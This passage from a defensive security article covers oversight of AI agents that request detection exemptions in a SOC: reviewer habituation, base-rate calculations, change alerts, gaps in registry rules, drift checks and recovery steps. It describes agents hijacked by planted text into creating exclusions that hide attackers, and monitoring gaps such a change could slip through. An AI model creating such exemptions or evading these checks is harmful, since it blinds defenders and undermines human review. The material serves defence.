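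Code review also resembles exemption review in that the reviewer can examine a proposed change without having to answer immediately. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, but Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were putting in less effort.

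A manager may struggle to spot that decline in the comments themselves. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which draws on the same collection of reviews, found that half the comments had 11 words or fewer, too short for many measures of wording to work well.

Practitioners' own accounts fit these results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A request to add an exclusion falls into that group, but reviewers may stop noticing such requests if the agent makes several a day.

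None of these studies tested security analysts approving exemptions, so the rates are a warning rather than a forecast.

### A reviewer with 200 requests a month

Suppose a SOC's agents submit 200 exemption requests a month, one of which is malicious. The reviewer rejects 80% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. The expected number of rejections each month is:

malicious: 1 × 0.80 = 0.80

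legitimate: 199 × 0.05 = 9.95

total: 10.75

Only about 7% of the rejected requests are malicious (0.80 ÷ 10.75). The reviewer approves an average of 0.2 malicious requests a month, or 2.4 a year. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of malicious requests, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the reviewer would approve about 10.4 a year.

The feedback a reviewer gets encourages leniency. About 93% of rejections turn out to be mistakes, and each mistake leaves a colleague with a noisy alert and a reason to complain. Nobody complains about a wrongly approved exemption. A reviewer who responded only to this feedback would reject fewer requests and appear to be improving.

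Reviewing 200 requests at 15 minutes each also takes 50 hours a month. If software could settle 160 of them by matching each to a genuine approval, the other 40 would take ten hours. If the malicious request were among those 40 and the rejection rates stayed the same, about 29% of rejected requests would be malicious, so the reviewer would have more reason to take suspicion seriously. An expected 2.4 malicious requests a year would still get through unless the reviewer used the extra time to look more closely.

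Requiring a second reviewer's approval as well could reduce that number to 0.48 a year if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but it would nearly double the number of legitimate requests rejected, to about 19 a month. Two people who read the same misleading account will often make the same mistake, so giving one reviewer an independent view may help more than adding another.

A team can't measure its reviewers' catch rate from real requests, because it doesn't know which malicious ones they approved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with proposals that contain a serious error but are blocked before they can take effect. It also suggests tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject requests. If approval is a formality, the agent is in practice acting on its own, even if its settings require human approval.

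Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches harmful requests. If a reviewer caught eight of ten planted requests, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. The tests are still useful because they make harmful requests less rare and give the reviewer feedback on wrong approvals. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

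### Alerts when an exemption changes

Every new or edited exemption should be recorded in a log that the agent can't edit, delete or disconnect. Each change must also trigger an alert to someone other than the agent, because an agent that triages alerts could close the one about its own change.

Some vendors already supply such alerts. Songer's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified*, a detection rule for Elastic, checks the activity log of Microsoft's Azure cloud every five minutes for changes to suppression rules. It reads Azure's own record of the change, so it doesn't depend on any laptop. Elastic rates the alert "low" severity, and Palo Alto Networks rates a similar one, *An Azure Suppression Rule was created*, "informational". Those ratings make sense when most changes are legitimate, but a busy team may never look at the alerts.

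The alerts can also have exemptions. Songer's rule comes with a guide to reducing false positives, which advises teams to identify automated processes that regularly update suppression rules and exclude them from alerting. A security agent that tunes alerts is such a process, so a team that followed this advice would no longer be alerted when the agent created a suppression rule, even if it did so for an attacker.

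Comparing each change with the approval records would be safer than exempting the agent. In the 200-request example, reviewers approve about 189 exemptions a month, or six a day. Software could record a change without an alert if it exactly matched an approval, and raise a high-severity alert if it didn't. The team would then learn about changes that bypassed review.

Microsoft's products record many of these changes, but not all in one place. According to Microsoft, a Sentinel audit log stores a detection rule's settings before and after each change, along with who made the change, when, and from which IP address. A team has to turn this log on, and Microsoft says it currently covers only detection rules, so another log would have to record an edit to a list of trusted addresses.

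Microsoft Purview, a separate auditing service, logs changes made in the Defender portal. Microsoft tells customers on one page to turn auditing on before they search this log, but says on another that it is on by default. A team should therefore check that auditing is on and avoid giving the agent any role that could turn it off.

### Do registry rules detect changes made through a console?

Many detection rules for antivirus exclusions watch the registry on each Windows computer. MITRE's *Detection of Defense Impairment through Disabled or Modified Tools across OS Platforms* (2025), for example, looks for tampering with exclusion lists partly through records of registry changes. A separate method for cloud services looks for actions that stop or delete monitoring. It suggests using accounts to distinguish attackers from authorised staff, which wouldn't help with a manipulated agent, because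 the agent's account is authorised.

Splunk's published rule is a concrete example. Dick and Contreras, in *Windows Defender Exclusion Registry Entry*, search for changes in the part of the registry that holds exclusions set by central policy. But Microsoft documents three registry locations for Defender's settings, and which one applies depends on the tool that made the change. Comparing those locations with the May 2024 version of Splunk's rule gives this result:

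| Tool that adds the exclusion | Type of setting | Does the rule's search cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Group Policy, Configuration Manager, or Defender for Endpoint's security settings management | Policy | Yes, if the exclusion is readable in the registry |
| Intune, or Configuration Manager attached to Microsoft's cloud | Device management | No |
| PowerShell and other local tools | Local | No |

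The rule would therefore miss an exclusion that an agent added through Intune. It would also miss one that malware added with PowerShell, unless another rule watched the local settings. A team could search all three locations, but this no longer works on every computer. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that computers using Defender for Endpoint's configuration management would stop storing readable exclusions in the registry from March. Administrators can't monitor exclusions through the registry on those computers and have to use Microsoft's own PowerShell queries instead.

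Even where a registry rule works, it detects a console change only after the change reaches a computer. One exclusion sent to 4,000 computers could produce 4,000 registry events, which would probably identify the service that applied the policy, not the agent that requested it. A team also needs the console's audit log, which is a better source for who made the change, and a query on the computer, which is a better source for which exclusions are in force.

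### Comparing live settings with approved ones

A change alert works only if the monitoring is running when the change happens. Regularly comparing live settings with a stored list of approved exemptions can catch changes that alerts missed. The agent should not be able to edit that list.

The comparison has to use the exclusions in force on each computer, not just those in the console. According to Microsoft, Defender by default merges exclusions that a local administrator adds with those the organisation sends out, so a team that checked only its Intune policy would miss the local ones.

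Vendors can change the settings too. From 12 October 2026, a new built-in tuning rule in Defender keeps possible leaks of sensitive data from appearing as alerts by default, according to Microsoft (2026). The data remains searchable, and administrators can turn the rule off. A good comparison would flag this change so someone could decide whether to accept it. If the software accepted every vendor change automatically, it might also accept an attacker's rule with an official-sounding name.

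A daily comparison of current exclusions with the approved list could leave an unapproved exclusion in place for up to a day, which is long enough for a ransomware attack. It would not flag a harmful exclusion that a reviewer had approved, because that exclusion would be on the list. To catch one of these, the team has to look at what the exclusion is hiding.

One MITRE ATT&CK detection strategy is to monitor excluded folders for suspicious files, regardless of how the exclusion was created. To reduce false alarms, its settings include a list of programs that normally write to those folders. That list is another exemption, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

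### Harmless tests

A team can also test whether its defences still respond. The EICAR file is harmless text that antivirus products deliberately treat as malware. If a scanner doesn't flag it in an ordinary folder, either an exclusion covers the file or the scanner isn't working. For a detection rule, the team can create a harmless event that matches the rule and check that an alert reaches the analysts' queue. Checking only that the rule matched would miss a suppression rule, which acts after the match.

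Splunk supplies recorded data that customers can replay to test Dick and Contreras's rule. A replay shows whether the search still works, but not whether laptops still record the events it needs. A test must start on a real computer to check that the events are being recorded.

Tests are best at finding broad exemptions. A test file placed anywhere on a drive would reveal an exclusion for the whole drive, but it would reveal an exclusion for one folder only if it were in that folder, and it would not reveal an exclusion for another file's hash. Tests also miss exemptions on computers they don't include. If the hypothetical firm tested 40 randomly chosen computers out of 4,000, it would have a 1% chance of including a particular laptop. Staff also have to avoid exempting the test alerts just because they are harmless, since that would hide a failed test.

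### Reviewing old exemptions

At 189 approvals a month, the example SOC would approve about 2,270 exemptions in a year. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 189 hours. Expiry dates would shorten the list, but the team would still have to choose which exemptions to review first.

Of SigmaHQ's file-path exclusions, 12.3% were both broad and easy for an ordinary program to match. If the same share of the SOC's exemptions were, reviewing those first would mean about 280 reviews, or 23 hours. Some narrow harmful exemptions would be left for later, so the team could also review a random sample of the rest and any exemption whose justification it can't trace to a trusted source.

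Old exemptions need the same independent review as new requests, because the comment saved with an exemption may only repeat the attacker's false claim. An agent's recommendation to keep an exemption shouldn't count as that review.

### Recovering from a harmful exemption

When a team finds a harmful exemption, it should save a copy of the entry and its history before removing the entry. Songer's guide recommends temporarily disabling a suppression rule, which restores the alerts and keeps the rule as evidence. The team has to remove an exclusion from the console that distributes it, because the console could send it back to a computer where only the local copy was deleted. The team should then query the affected computers to confirm the removal, including laptops that were offline at the time.

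The next step is to suspend the agent's write access, within minutes if possible, because it could read the planted text again and recreate the exemption. Any playbook that acts on the agent's verdicts needs to stop too. The agent can keep read access if the team needs the agent for other work, but people should check its conclusions until they know what misled it.

The team can then look for other changes the agent made, starting from the earliest time it could have read the planted text. These include exemptions, edits to trusted lists and computer groups, disabled log feeds, and alerts closed as false positives. For some of these changes, the audit logs can show the earlier settings. Searching stored data for the same text may also reveal other agents that read it.

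After restoring the settings, the team should re-run its detection rules over the events stored while the exemption was in force. How much this recovers depends on which events were still recorded during the exemption and how long the company keeps its logs. If the exemption lasted 120 days and the logs go back 90, the events from the first 30 days are gone. The original agent shouldn't review the results, because the events may contain the text that hijacked it.

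Finally, investigators need to examine what ran under the exemption. For an excluded folder, that means finding every program that ran from it, what started each one, which accounts it used and which outside servers it contacted. Investigators should copy suspicious files before a new scan deletes them, because they may need the files' hashes to search other computers. A program that ran from the folder may also have stolen passwords or installed copies of itself elsewhere, which the intruder can keep using after the exclusion is removed.
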